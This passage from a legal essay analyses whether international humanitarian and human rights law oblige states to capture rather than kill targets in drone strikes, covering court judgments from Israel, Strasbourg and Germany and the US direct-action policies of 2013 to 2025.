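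The drafting history can support either side. States replaced the words about means of defence, and Goodman thinks they wanted a broader phrase that would include the defenceless. Reeves and Thurnher reply that the final text omits those words and that the records do not show a consensus for the idea. Uruguay had openly proposed deleting the words about means of defence.

### The replies of Schmitt and Corn

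Michael Schmitt, who then chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, denied any duty to wound or capture. But in *Wound, capture, or kill*, Schmitt (2013) would count fighters whom soldiers have "effectively captured" as out of the fight, and he accepts that this would often lead to Goodman's result. This category presumably covers the man in the shower, whom armed soldiers have already cornered.

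The two approaches can give different results when no soldier is close enough to seize the target. Schmitt's test is whether the attacker already controls the fighter, and Goodman's is whether the attacker could easily and safely gain control. The man in the farmhouse, with a drone overhead and soldiers an hour away by road, is not effectively captured under Schmitt's test, but Goodman's rule might still protect him.

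Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, rejects the duty more firmly. In *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*, Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013) argue that the law of war authorises lethal force as a first resort against an identified enemy fighter until he is out of the fight. In an exchange on Lawfare, a national security law blog, they added that Goodman's support comes from commentators and that states have not recognised the duty.

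Reeves and Thurnher object that a duty to capture would shift the burden of surrender. Under the usual rule, a fighter who wants to surrender has to make that clear, and his opponents then have to accept. If soldiers first had to work out whether they could capture him, they would take on a danger that he could remove by putting his hands up.

Both sides accept that armies often capture enemies when they can. Goodman's critics attribute this to policy, and a practice becomes customary law only when states follow it out of a sense of legal obligation. Goodman answers that they should produce examples of a state killing an enemy it could easily have captured and defending this as lawful. That is a fair challenge, but the lack of such examples does not establish a duty. No treaty plainly states the duty, and the states that fight most seem unwilling to accept it. Goodman himself, on Lawfare,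 called the view that no such rule exists "mainstream". Present law is therefore better read as imposing no general duty to capture, while protecting a fighter who is already helpless in front of his attackers.

In *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers* (2010), Gabriella Blum, a professor at Harvard Law School, proposed changing the law so that a soldier's status would no longer be enough to make him a target. Attackers would have to consider whether he poses a real threat, spare him if he does not, and capture or disable an enemy rather than kill him whenever feasible. Goodman notes that Blum agrees with the critics that states rejected Pictet's position.

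Blum's proposal depends on the threat that the targeted soldier poses to anyone, so the attacker's own safety does not directly affect how it applies. An army cook asleep in a barracks is no more dangerous to an infantry patrol than to a drone crew. Deciding what counts as a threat is difficult, because a rifleman asleep tonight may be shooting tomorrow.

### The Israeli judgment of 2006

Israel's Supreme Court imposed a duty of this kind in December 2006, before the ICRC published its guidance. The Public Committee against Torture in Israel, a human rights organisation, had challenged the government's policy of killing suspected members of armed groups. The Court upheld the policy in principle but set conditions, including that soldiers may not attack a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities "if a less harmful means can be employed".

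The Court named arrest, investigation and trial as the less harmful means. It thought them particularly practical in occupied territory, where the army controls the area. But it recognised that they are sometimes impossible, and that an arrest may put soldiers in too much danger or harm bystanders more than forgoing it would. The Court also required the army to have thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activities, and placed a heavy burden of proof on the army.

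The judgment is the strongest judicial support for a duty to choose less harmful means, but its reach is limited. The Court treated the targets as civilians who had temporarily lost their protection, not as combatants or members of a fighting force. It based the duty partly on the principle of proportionality in Israeli domestic law. The case also concerned an occupation, where policing is already part of the army's work. Other states can follow the Court's reasoning but don't have to.

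The Court's standard on risk is stricter than the ICRC's later one, which excuses soldiers from any additional risk. The Court excuses them only if the risk is "so great" that arrest cannot reasonably be expected of them. Goodman takes this to mean that soldiers must accept some danger to spare a life.

The ICRC's test depends on how much risk capture adds compared with killing, so it has the odd result that a safer way to kill can remove the duty to attempt capture. Suppose that soldiers are the only way to reach the man in the farmhouse, and that most of the danger is in getting there and back. A raid to kill him and a raid to capture him might then each carry a two per cent chance of losing a soldier. Capture adds no risk, so the soldiers should try to capture him. If a drone could kill him at no risk, capture would add two percentage points, and the test would no longer require it. Kahn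 wanted the opposite result. The Israeli test is less exposed to this problem because it depends on how dangerous the arrest itself would be.

Nils Melzer, the ICRC guidance's principal author, reached a similar practical conclusion in a study for the European Parliament, *Human Rights Implications of the Usage of Drones and Unmanned Robots* (2013). He thought military necessity was unlikely to restrain the drone strikes of that time very much, because trying to capture the targets would almost certainly have put the attacking forces at significant risk. The duty to capture would apply more often if local police or a ground robot could make the arrest.

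### What a safe attacker owes civilians

The attacker's safety more clearly affects the duty to take precautions for civilians. That duty requires only feasible precautions, which several weapons treaties define as those that are "practicable or practically possible" given all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Danger to the attacker's own forces is one such military consideration.

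A pilot attacking a house within range of anti-aircraft guns could fly over a second time to check whether children are still in the yard, but the gunners would be ready for her. The law requires every feasible precaution, and that danger may make the second pass unfeasible. If she faced no danger and everything else stayed the same, the second pass would be feasible, so the law would require it. The same reasoning applies to waiting until morning, fetching a smaller missile, or asking another analyst to look at the film. NATO's pilots over Kosovo could at least argue that they had to stay high to survive, but drone operators cannot.

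Melzer observes that drone operators often track a person for days or weeks and usually decide without the pressure of close combat. He concludes that this "allows - and therefore also requires - a particularly high level of precaution".

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, argue against a ban on autonomous weapons and say the law has never been about ensuring a fair fight. But they hold that what is feasible depends partly on the danger to the attacker. An attacker must accept greater risk for the sake of civilians if a reasonable attacker in the same position would do so. In their example, a commander could send an unmanned aircraft to locate enemy forces before launching an autonomous weapon into the area. He should do so if it would measurably improve identification, unless the aircraft would be at too much risk or is needed more urgently elsewhere.

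Even with no crew at risk, an attacker may have grounds for killing rather than capturing. Schmitt and Thurnher count the weapon's survival as a military consideration, and an army short of drones may have good reason not to lose one. The target may be about to escape, or troops on the ground may need help within minutes. But an army can replace a machine, and a reasonable commander would surely risk one where he would not risk a crew.

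Schmitt and Thurnher hold that an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would be expected to do less harm to civilians without reducing the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. The operator of a remotely piloted drone is already safe, so a commander cannot justify using an autonomous weapon instead of the drone by the need to protect the operator. He would need another reason, such as enemy jamming that cuts the drone's link to its operator. If the autonomous weapon is expected to do less harm to civilians, the same rule favours using it.

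An attacker who faces no risk must also tolerate less doubt about a target. If there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, the law presumes that he is, but Schmitt and Thurnher think a slight doubt does not prevent an attack. A reasonable attacker also weighs the protection of his own forces, the value of the target and the likelihood of another opportunity. A soldier who sees a figure with what may be a rifle could die if he waits to be sure, but a machine can wait. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest designers could program some machines to hold their fire until someone shoots at them. This would protect farmers whom a nervous soldier might have mistaken for fighters.

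In the farmhouse example, these duties can require the operators to delay a strike that the proportionality rule allows. If the sleeping man is so important that the deaths of the two civilians would not be excessive, the proportionality rule allows an attack tonight. But if the civilians are likely to leave for the fields at dawn and the operators can keep the man in view until then, the operators must wait, because waiting is feasible and would save two lives. They owe that delay to the civilians. The man himself benefits only from the duty to verify that he is a fighter, and once the civilians have gone, the operators may kill him.

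### Surrender and the ban on "no survivors"

A fighter may not be killed once he clearly shows that he intends to surrender, provided he stops fighting and does not try to escape. It is also unlawful to order that there be no survivors, to threaten this, or to conduct an operation on that basis, which lawyers call denial of quarter.

A drone cannot take prisoners. Melzer argues that this does not make it unlawful, because the law was never intended to ban surprise attacks or weapons that cannot take prisoners. A long-range gun cannot take prisoners either, and it is lawful. The law requires attackers to remain willing to accept a surrender and forbids methods designed to make survival impossible. So an attacker who uses a missile to kill the man in the farmhouse in his sleep has not denied him quarter, even though the man had no real chance to surrender.

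Reeves and Thurnher go further and say an attacker has no duty to offer a chance to surrender. The ICRC disagrees when lethal force is manifestly unnecessary. Policing rules, by contrast, normally require a warning.

The drone's operators also may not kill a man who is already out of the fight just because they cannot take him prisoner. If the first missile leaves him badly wounded, they may not fire a second one at him, even though his friends may carry him away. Melzer cites reports that American drones routinely fired again at wounded survivors and hit people who had come to help them. Such attacks, if deliberate, are war crimes. He adds that an order for a targeted killing is itself unlawful if it does not allow the operators to stop when the target becomes helpless.

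A remote operator has more time to recognise a surrender, and to look for civilians, because she is not at risk. An infantryman who mistakes a reach for a weapon for a surrender may be shot, while she can keep watching. But the target must know that someone is watching and have a way to respond. Melzer thought that the drone strikes of 2013 gave people no realistic opportunity to surrender. In the war in Ukraine, some Russian soldiers have since surrendered to small drones that they could see and followed them to Ukrainian lines. Autonomous weapons raise a further problem, because a machine may be unable to recognise a surrender at all.

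The philosophers Umbrello and Wood would extend the protection to people who have not surrendered. They argue that as autonomous weapons become more capable than human soldiers, the soldiers facing them will increasingly be "in the power" of those weapons under Article 41, and so out of the fight. On this reading, the existing treaty would support something like Kahn's conclusion, since a sufficiently superior weapon could not lawfully attack the soldiers it outmatches.

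The ICRC's commentary gives some support to a duty to capture, suggesting that land forces may have an enemy in their power when their firepower is so superior that they can force him to stop fighting. But a drone with one missile may be able to kill a man and still be unable to force him to stop, because it cannot give him an order or hold him afterwards. Article 41 also protects only people who refrain from hostile acts, so soldiers who keep firing at anyone would remain targets, however hopeless their position. The case for a duty to capture is much stronger when a machine can surround soldiers, tell them to drop their weapons and guard them until someone comes.

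Under present law, the attacker's safety therefore matters a great deal for civilians and people whose status is in doubt, but much less for a known fighter. If the attacker is safe, somebody is more likely to notice the fighter's surrender. Under the ICRC's disputed test, the fighter also has a right to be captured rather than killed, but only if capturing him, and not just killing him, would be safe.

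That is the position under the law of war alone. Some of the ICRC's experts wanted to base Section IX on the human right to life, but the prevailing view was to leave human rights law out of the guidance and to state that any further limits under that law still apply.

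## When does human rights law govern a strike abroad?

A state that fires a missile into another country may also be bound by human rights law. This depends on whether an armed conflict exists, whether the law of war applies where the missile lands, and whether the person attacked is within the state's jurisdiction, meaning that the state owes that person rights under the treaties it has joined.

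### Is there an armed conflict?

Without an armed conflict, a state cannot rely on the wartime targeting rules and can justify a killing only under the policing rules. Melzer stresses that whether the law of war applies depends on the facts, whatever the government calls the situation.

Any use of armed force by one state against another is enough to start an armed conflict between them, even if the victim does not shoot back and no soldier crosses a border. This is awkward for strikes like the one on Soleimani, because if one missile aimed at a foreign general creates an armed conflict, firing it also brings in the rules that make him a lawful target. The UN Charter's ban on force between states may still make the strike unlawful, but that is a wrong done to a state and gives the general himself no extra protection.

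Fighting against an armed group counts as an armed conflict only if it passes two tests. The group must be organised, which usually means that it has a recognisable command structure. The violence must also be intense or prolonged enough to go beyond riots and what the 1977 treaty on civil wars calls "isolated and sporadic acts of violence". Melzer adds a presumption that such violence is a police matter until there is enough evidence that it passes both tests.

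Governments often apply the tests to suit themselves, and Melzer gives examples of a government denying a conflict and of one defining conflict too broadly. By 2013 Mexico had sent more than 50,000 troops against drug traffickers, with thousands of casualties over several years, but its government did not accept that it was in an armed conflict. In its "war on terror", the United States stretched the idea of armed conflict to cover almost any operation against terrorists. Melzer accepts that a state can be in an armed conflict with a group that operates across borders, but he finds it hard to judge whether al-Qaeda and its affiliates were coherent enough to count as a single party.

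Could a state pass the intensity test by its own strikes, against a group that hardly fights at all? The tests don't specify whose violence counts. Judges at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, who did much to develop them, looked at things like the number of clashes, the weapons, the casualties and how many people had fled, which mostly measure the total. But the definition requires a confrontation between two sides, and Melzer looks for a group whose sustained violence the police can no longer contain. His reading seems better. If a state's own missiles were enough, a government could escape the policing rules by firing often. (The American strikes on suspected drug boats raise this problem.)

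A campaign that poses no risk to the attacker, the kind that troubled Kahn and Renic, can still be an armed conflict in law, because the targeted group's attacks on other people count towards the intensity test. The tests for armed conflict exclude one-sided violence, in which the people under attack are not fighting anybody.

### Does the law of war follow a fighter into a country at peace?

Suppose the man from the farmhouse moves to a peaceful country but remains a fighter in the ongoing conflict at home. Melzer and Schmitt think the law of war still applies to him. In Melzer's view, it governs relations between the warring parties wherever they meet, including on the high seas and in neutral countries, as long as the attack is connected with the conflict. Gaggioli instead holds that a state using force outside the warring parties' territory must follow the policing rules, and reports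 that the ICRC agrees.

Melzer's reason is that the law of war regulates fighting and was never meant to stop it from spreading. The law of neutrality and the UN Charter serve that purpose. Under the Charter, a state may use force on another's territory only with that state's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence. Melzer notes growing acceptance since the attacks of 11 September 2001 that a state which cannot or will not stop an armed group on its soil may have to tolerate force against that group. So an attacker abroad must justify both using force on another state's territory and killing the person targeted.

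The UN Charter's limits on force protect states rather than the people targeted. If the government of the territory consents to a strike, the person targeted has only the protection of the wartime targeting rules, which allow him to be killed in his bed. Gaggioli partly answers this problem by noting that the consenting government still has human rights duties to people on its territory, and that inviting in another state's drone does not remove them. She also argues that lawyers should not draw the limits of human rights law and the law of war in a way that leaves some killings under neither.

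The ICRC's view is persuasive for the flat in the capital, where police can make an arrest and nobody is fighting. It is harder to defend for a mountain camp outside any government's control, from which fighters launch attacks across the border. Even if nobody could arrest a commander there, the policing rules would forbid killing him until he posed an imminent threat, so he would be safe for weeks if he planned to order his next attack in a month. Melzer's view has the opposite weakness, since it treats the flat like the camp. States have not settled on either view, and Gaggioli lists strikes in Pakistan, the Philippines, Somalia, Syria and Yemen as cases whose legal classification lawyers dispute.

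### Who is within a state's jurisdiction?

Human rights treaties generally protect people within a state's jurisdiction, which at home means nearly everyone. The European Court of Human Rights has given different answers over the years about how far jurisdiction extends abroad. The Court hears cases only against members of the Council of Europe. The United States is not a member, but several members fly armed drones.

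The Court took a narrow view in *Banković* (2001), a case from the Kosovo air war that prompted Kahn's argument. NATO had bombed the Serbian state broadcaster's building in Belgrade, and survivors and relatives of the dead complained that this violated the right to life. The Court held that jurisdiction is mainly territorial and that the victims had been outside it, because NATO controlled the airspace but not the ground. Under this ruling, being hit by a state's missile is not enough to give someone rights against that state under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court later described the bombing as an "instantaneous extraterritorial act".

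In *Al-Skeini* (2011), the Court found an exception to this. British soldiers had killed Iraqi civilians in Basra while the United Kingdom was an occupying power there. The Court found that Britain had taken over some of a government's normal functions, including security in south-east Iraq, and so had authority over people its soldiers killed during security operations. It also held that the rights a state owes a person abroad can be limited to those relevant to his situation, a division of rights it had rejected in *Banković*.

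*Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021) reached the opposite result. It concerned the war of August 2008, in which some 850 people died, according to Longobardo and Wallace's *The 2021 ECtHR Decision in Georgia v Russia (II)*. The Court held that while enemy armies were fighting for control "in a context of chaos", neither controlled the area, so Russia's military operations during the five days of active fighting fell outside its jurisdiction. Gavron and Leach (2021) collected the hostile reactions, including those of the Court's own judges. One judge called the judgment a "pernicious progeny of Banković", and three others thought the majority had confirmed the maxim that law falls silent in war.

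The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) sets out what was left. A state had jurisdiction over people abroad in roughly four situations:

- it controlled the territory, directly or through a local administration that it ran
- its agents held the person in custody
- its agents used force against a particular person at close quarters
- it had taken on responsibility for security in the area, as Britain had in Basra.

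The Court's example of "proximate targeting" is *Carter v. Russia* (2021), which concerned the poisoning of the former Russian agent Alexander Litvinenko in London. The phrase fits a poisoner at a hotel table much better than someone operating a remote weapon from another continent. Because the Court requires closeness, the distance that keeps an attacker safe may also keep the target outside the treaty, which is nearly the reverse of what Kahn wanted.

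### What the July 2025 judgment changed

Ukraine complained about Russian military attacks on its territory from 2014 to 2022, many of them on places that Russia never controlled. France and the United Kingdom, which had intervened in the case, urged the Court to keep its 2021 position. *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (Khachatryan, 2025) reports that the British government warned against opening battlefield decisions to unlimited scrutiny in Strasbourg.

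On 9 July 2025 the Court held that the people affected by these attacks had been within Russia's jurisdiction. It found that Russia had planned the attacks over a long period, which was "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". It also found that Russia had assumed a degree of responsibility for the people it attacked, even where it had not yet gained control, because it was attacking to take and keep Ukrainian territory. The finding covers the period up to 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention.

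Under the judgment, the exception for chaos no longer covers every active phase of a war. An attacker can also now become responsible for people in an area by attacking it with the aim of seizing it, whereas in Basra responsibility came from running the area's security.

Khachatryan reads the judgment more broadly, as establishing that "launching and directing sustained, organized attacks is sufficient" for jurisdiction, but the Court's reasoning does not go that far. The Court links Russia's responsibility to the aim of removing territory from Ukraine's control, and it describes *Banković* as a case of military action outside any such context, without overruling it.

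A drone strike on one man in a third country is at least as carefully planned as anything Russia did, so a government could not argue that it happened in the chaos of battle. But such a strike usually isn't meant to take territory. If a British drone killed a man in Yemen, his family would have a better argument before the European Court of Human Rights than in 2021, but could still easily lose.

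Other bodies have been readier to find jurisdiction. In the *Alejandre* case, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights held Cuba responsible for shooting down two small private aircraft in international airspace, where it controlled neither territory nor the people on board. Melzer suggests that the difference from *Banković* may lie in the kind of operation, because he thinks the deliberate killing of a selected individual is much more likely to create jurisdiction than large-scale bombing. He accepts that the point is unsettled. The German lawyer Robert Frau, writing in the Groningen Journal of International Law's *Drones in International Law* (2013), also argued for a broader concept of jurisdiction that would cover more uses of unmanned systems.

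Melzer argues that jurisdiction mainly decides which court or committee can hear a complaint. He holds that the ban on arbitrary killing is also part of customary law and binds every state everywhere. Gaggioli reports that the ICRC agrees. A family whose complaint fails for lack of jurisdiction may therefore have suffered a violation and have no body that can hear the complaint.

### General Comment 36 and the American and Israeli objections

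Unlike the European Convention, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds the United States and Israel. In General Comment 36 (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee took a much wider view of jurisdiction than the European Court. In its view, a state must respect the right to life of everyone over whose enjoyment of that right it has power or effective control. This includes people outside any territory the state controls if its military activities affect their right to life "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". A person a drone operator is targeting plainly meets that description.

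The Committee also wrote in the comment that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgment raise difficult questions about the right to life, including who is legally and morally responsible for their use. It concluded that states should not develop or deploy them, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law. This puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, but it does not ban such weapons or commit states to the policing rules.

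General comments are authoritative but not binding, and the United States rejects the Committee's position on jurisdiction. The Covenant requires each state to ensure rights to everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". Since 1995 American governments have read the "and" to mean that both conditions must be met. On this reading, a person outside American territory has no rights against the United States under the Covenant. Israel has also told the Committee that the Covenant does not apply outside Israeli territory.

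Gaggioli describes a 2010 memorandum in which Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, argued that neither the treaty's wording nor its negotiating history required the American reading. Koh argued that a state must respect the rights of anyone under its authority or effective control, even abroad, but has a duty to protect people from others only at home. Gaggioli finds this distinction unconvincing, and the Obama administration kept to the 1995 view. The International Court of Justice had already rejected Israel's position in 2004, when it applied the Covenant to the occupied Palestinian territory. The United States and Israel are in a minority, but they are among the heaviest users of targeted killing, and neither lets individuals bring complaints against it to the Committee.

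### The Ramstein judgment

The German Constitutional Court considered what a state owes to people whom an ally kills with help from its territory. In August 2012 an American drone killed relatives of Ahmed and Khaled bin Ali Jaber in their home village in Yemen. According to ECCHR's *No responsibility, no consequences*, published by the human rights organisation that supported the family, the United States could not steer its drones over Yemen in real time without data that passes through its air base at Ramstein in Germany. American officials had told the German defence ministry in 2010 and 2011 that they were building a satellite relay station there, partly to control armed drones abroad, and the ministry had raised no objection.

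The family sued the German government in 2014 and lost in Cologne, but won in part before an appeal court in Münster in 2019. That court ordered the government to make sure that the United States used Ramstein for strikes in Yemen only in accordance with international law (Talmon 2021). The Federal Administrative Court reversed this in 2020 because it found that Germany had already taken sufficient diplomatic steps.

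In its judgment of 15 July 2025, Germany's Constitutional Court found that the constitution contains a general mandate to protect fundamental human rights and the core rules of the law of war, including in cases with a foreign element (Frau and Brunner, 2026, *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*). This mandate can become a duty that an individual may enforce, even one who is neither German nor living in Germany, if two conditions are met. The killing must have a sufficient link to the German state, through a specific contribution of some weight. There must also be a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate the rules that protect life. Past violations can be evidence of that danger, but they do not prove it by themselves.

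The claimants failed on the second condition. According to Frau and Brunner, the relay station provided a sufficient link, but the Court gave great weight to the German government's legal assessment, as long as it was tenable. It held that the American interpretation of the law of war, on who may be a target and how much harm to bystanders is acceptable, was also tenable, and that American practice stayed within it. The Court did not go so far as to find the strikes lawful. Most disputes about drone strikes are between interpretations that lawyers can defend, so claimants will find it hard to meet the condition when the strikes are by an ally that explains its position carefully.

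In February 2026 the same court declined to hear a Palestinian man from Gaza's challenge to German exports of tank parts to Israel. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026), by two lawyers from the organisation that backed both this case and the Ramstein case, objects that the judges treated the existence of export laws as proof that those laws protect anyone. The lawyers have an obvious interest, but the duty recognised in the Ramstein case has so far not helped a claimant in either case.

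### When both bodies of law apply

A man targeted in an armed conflict has a right to life against the attacker if he is within the attacker's jurisdiction. Where the law of war also applies, that right does not by itself bring in the policing rules. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the right not to be killed arbitrarily continues in war, and that the law of war, as the more specific law, decides which killings in hostilities are arbitrary. The Human Rights Committee similarly treats lethal force that complies with the law of war as generally not arbitrary in General Comment 36.

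The European Convention is harder to apply to war because it does not use the word "arbitrary". It allows only force that is absolutely necessary to defend someone from unlawful violence, make an arrest, prevent an escape, or quell a riot or insurrection. Defeating an enemy army is not one of these purposes. A state can suspend the rule for "lawful acts of war" by giving formal notice, but Russia had not done so. Taken literally, the Convention would have forbidden Russian soldiers to kill a sleeping Ukrainian soldier, as the policing rules do.

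In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held that the law of war never displaces the Convention but is a tool for interpreting it, "so far as possible" in harmony. The court had taken this approach to detention in *Hassan v. United Kingdom* (2014), accepting that Britain could hold prisoners under the law of war without having suspended the Convention. In 2025 it conceded that the two might conflict on the right to life. But the law of war also forbids the killings for which the court condemned Russia, such as indiscriminate attacks and the execution of prisoners, so the court did not have to decide whether killing a fighter lawfully under the law of war can violate the Convention.

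The downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014 shows what human rights law adds to the law of war. A Russian-supplied missile killed all 298 people on board. The Dutch government told the European Court of Human Rights that the launcher, used without the rest of its system, could recognise only its own side's military aircraft and marked everything else as hostile, including airliners. The Court found that the launch breached both the law of war and the right to life. It also found that Russia had failed to take measures beforehand to reduce the danger to civil aircraft or to investigate afterwards. The law of war alone would not have given the victims' families a judgment on planning and investigation.

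The policing rules still govern some force used during an armed conflict. Melzer mentions force against suspected criminals, crowds and people crossing a border, none of which is part of the fighting. The split among the Geneva experts showed that the man in the farmhouse is a borderline case. General Comment 36 would not give him a right to be arrested rather than attacked, but the Committee thinks a state should generally disclose the legal basis for such attacks and whether it considered less harmful alternatives. The operators' government would therefore at least have to explain why it did not send the soldiers.

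## What standards have states applied to drone strikes?

On 3 November 2002 the CIA fired a missile from a Predator drone at a car in Yemen's Marib province. It killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harithi, whom American officials linked to the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole, and five other people, one of them an American citizen. There was no fighting nearby, and the Yemeni government had agreed to the strike. It was the first known targeted killing by drone away from a battlefield.

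Sweden's foreign minister, Anna Lindh, called the 2002 US drone strike in Yemen a summary execution, whether or not Yemen had consented. Asma Jahangir, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called it "a clear case of extrajudicial killing". The US government answered that it was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and that a human rights official had no mandate to examine military operations in such a conflict. That disagreement has changed little since, but from 2013 the US government also wrote rules for its own strikes that borrow from policing, and other governments have had to explain strikes of their own.

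### Alston's criticism in 2010

Philip Alston, Jahangir's successor, reported on targeted killing to the UN Human Rights Council in May 2010. He accepted that the law treats a missile fired from a drone the same as one fired from a helicopter, so drone strikes could be lawful in an armed conflict. Outside armed conflict, he thought a drone killing would almost never be legal, because police may not set out to kill a suspect and a drone cannot arrest one. He also considered the killing of anyone else in such a strike an arbitrary deprivation of life.

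Alston also worried that crews who fight through screens might develop a "Playstation" mentality to killing. He gave little evidence for this, and air force researchers have since found considerable distress among drone crews. His complaint about secrecy was stronger. The CIA would not reveal whom it might kill, on what legal basis, or how many bystanders had died, so nobody outside the government could check its claims.

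Two months earlier, Harold Koh of the State Department had defended the strikes on two grounds, the armed conflict with al-Qaeda and the right of self-defence. He said that on either ground the government owed its targets no legal process before killing them. Alston objected that a state's right to use force on another state's territory does not settle whether it may kill a particular person there.

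### The 2013 rules, clause by clause

On 22 May 2013, President Obama approved a single set of rules for raids and strikes outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities". The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) is usually called the Presidential Policy Guidance. "Areas of active hostilities" was a policy label that in mid-2016 included Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, where the armed forces could rely on the ordinary wartime rules. The administration kept the Guidance secret until August 2016, when a lawsuit was about to force its disclosure.

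Before a lethal strike, officials had to conclude that:

- capture was not feasible at the time
- the local government could not or would not deal with the threat to Americans
- no other reasonable alternative would deal with it
- the target was present, to a near certainty
- no non-combatant would be hurt, also to a near certainty.

A named target also had to pose "a continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons".

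The capture clause comes closest to the policing rules. Officials had to prefer capture even when they had no court or foreign prison ready for the suspect, and they could not use a strike as punishment or as a substitute for trial. If capture became feasible after they had approved a killing, they were supposed to pursue it. But the published text does not define "feasible", and officials reviewing a capture plan had to consider the risk to American personnel. The clause also required less of planners than the European Court did in the Gibraltar case, because they had to consider only whether capture was possible on the day. A government that has drones within reach of a suspect, but no soldiers and no working relationship with the local police, will usually find capture impossible.

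The threat clause resembles the policing standard, but "continuing, imminent" meant something much looser than the seconds in which Heyns had measured imminence for policing. In a white paper on killing American leaders of al-Qaeda, which NBC News published in February 2013, the Justice Department argued that the government did not need "clear evidence that a specific attack" would take place in the immediate future. It reasoned that al-Qaeda's leaders plotted all the time and that the government could not expect to know of every plot. A leader who had recently helped to plan attacks, and had not given this up, therefore remained an imminent threat. The White House also ordered a yearly review of whether the people approved for killing still met the standard, which suggests that someone could count as an imminent threat for a whole year.

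In its white paper, the Justice Department also considered how long the chance to strike might last, but only as a reason to act sooner. That makes some sense for commandos who will get one opportunity. A drone crew that can circle for days and return next week has many opportunities, so the same factor should make it harder for the crew to call a threat imminent.

The clause on civilians was stricter than the law of war, which forbids expected civilian deaths only if they are excessive. Under the Guidance, a single bystander beside an important commander was normally enough to stop a strike. Even the policing rules are not always this strict, since police may have to fire at a gunman in a crowd if nothing else will stop him killing more people. But the Guidance did not count people as non-combatants if the law of war or the right of national self-defence made them lawful targets. The clause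 therefore did not protect a driver if analysts wrongly took him for a member of the group.

The Guidance omitted other parts of the policing rules. It imposed no duty to warn. It was classified top secret, whereas Gaggioli's test of legality calls for public law. It required the agency that carried out a strike to report on it to the White House within 48 hours, but did not require an independent investigation in which relatives could take part. The President could approve strikes outside the Guidance in "extraordinary cases", and its final section stated that it gave no one a right enforceable in court.

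Under the Guidance, an American crew watching the man in the farmhouse could not have fired that night, because soldiers could reach him by road and two civilians were in the house. If he threatened only his own government, the crew could not have fired at any time. But if he had plotted against Americans, no soldiers could reach him and the civilians had left for the fields, it would have let the crew kill him in his sleep, which the policing rules would not allow.

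### Strikes on unidentified people

The United States has also fired at people whose names it did not know, because their behaviour matched what analysts expected of militants. Officials call these signature strikes, and the CIA reportedly began them in Pakistan in 2008.

The law of war does not require attackers to know a fighter's name, and soldiers in ordinary battles almost never do. Attackers must still verify that their targets are fighters. In 2013, Kevin Jon Heller assessed the patterns reportedly used to select drone targets. He thought some were adequate evidence, such as planning attacks or moving weapons for al-Qaeda, but others were not, such as being a man of fighting age in an area of known militant activity.

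Policing rules don't require knowing a target's name either. Both standards allow killing a man who is driving a truck bomb towards a market, because of what he is visibly doing. Policing rules forbid shooting someone because his behaviour suggests that he belongs to a dangerous group.

The 2013 Guidance mixed these two kinds of evidence. It let agencies strike targets other than named individuals if the targets posed a continuing, imminent threat, and its published examples are vehicle bombs and stores of explosives, which are similar to the truck in the market. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that Obama had secretly exempted the CIA's strikes in Pakistan from the imminence requirement. That January, a strike there killed two al-Qaeda hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom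 that tracked American strikes, classed it as a signature strike. The operators were in no danger and had plenty of time, but the White House said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had given no sign of the hostages.

### The revisions of 2017, 2022 and 2025

President Trump replaced the Guidance in 2017 with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (White House, 2017). President Biden set interim rules on his first day in office (White House, 2021) and signed the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* in October 2022. Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored the 2017 rules, which the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) described in February 2026 as the current framework.

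| | 2013 | 2017, and again since January 2025 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Must be infeasible | "Generally preferred" if a risk analysis finds it practical | Must be infeasible |
| Threat | The target must pose a continuing, imminent threat | The group must pose one, or be in ongoing hostilities with the United States | The named target must pose one |
| Civilians | Near certainty of no harm | Near certainty, but plans may vary it | Near certainty, unless the President approves a variance |
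| Unidentified targets | Allowed if they pose such a threat | No separate rule | Only with a variance |
| Approval of a named target | Head of the agency if senior officials agree, otherwise the President | At the level that the agency's approved plan sets | The President |

The 2017 rules departed furthest from policing standards because they applied the threat test to the group instead of the person. Membership in a group at war with the United States was enough to meet the test, as it is under wartime targeting rules. The 2017 rules still called for using lethal force only when no other reasonable alternative would address the threat.

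On paper, the 2017 rules also kept the requirement of near certainty that no civilian would be hurt. Semafor nevertheless reported that the 2017 change lowered the standard. This is probably because the plans for particular countries could depart from it. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Biden's officials had found that some plans kept near certainty for women and children but accepted "reasonable certainty" for adult men.

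The 2022 rules returned to targeting named individuals, whom the President himself had to approve. The memorandum still allowed him to approve variances for unidentified targets, one at a time or in advance for a whole country, so an analysis on Just Security, an American law and policy forum, went too far in concluding that the rules ended signature strikes. According to Kokotakis (2023), the rules applied everywhere except Iraq and Syria. They also left agencies free to defend American personnel and foreign partners who were under attack or facing one. Many of the strikes in Somalia in those years defended Somali troops, which helps explain why Just Security's *What the White House Use of Force Policy Means* predicted little change there.

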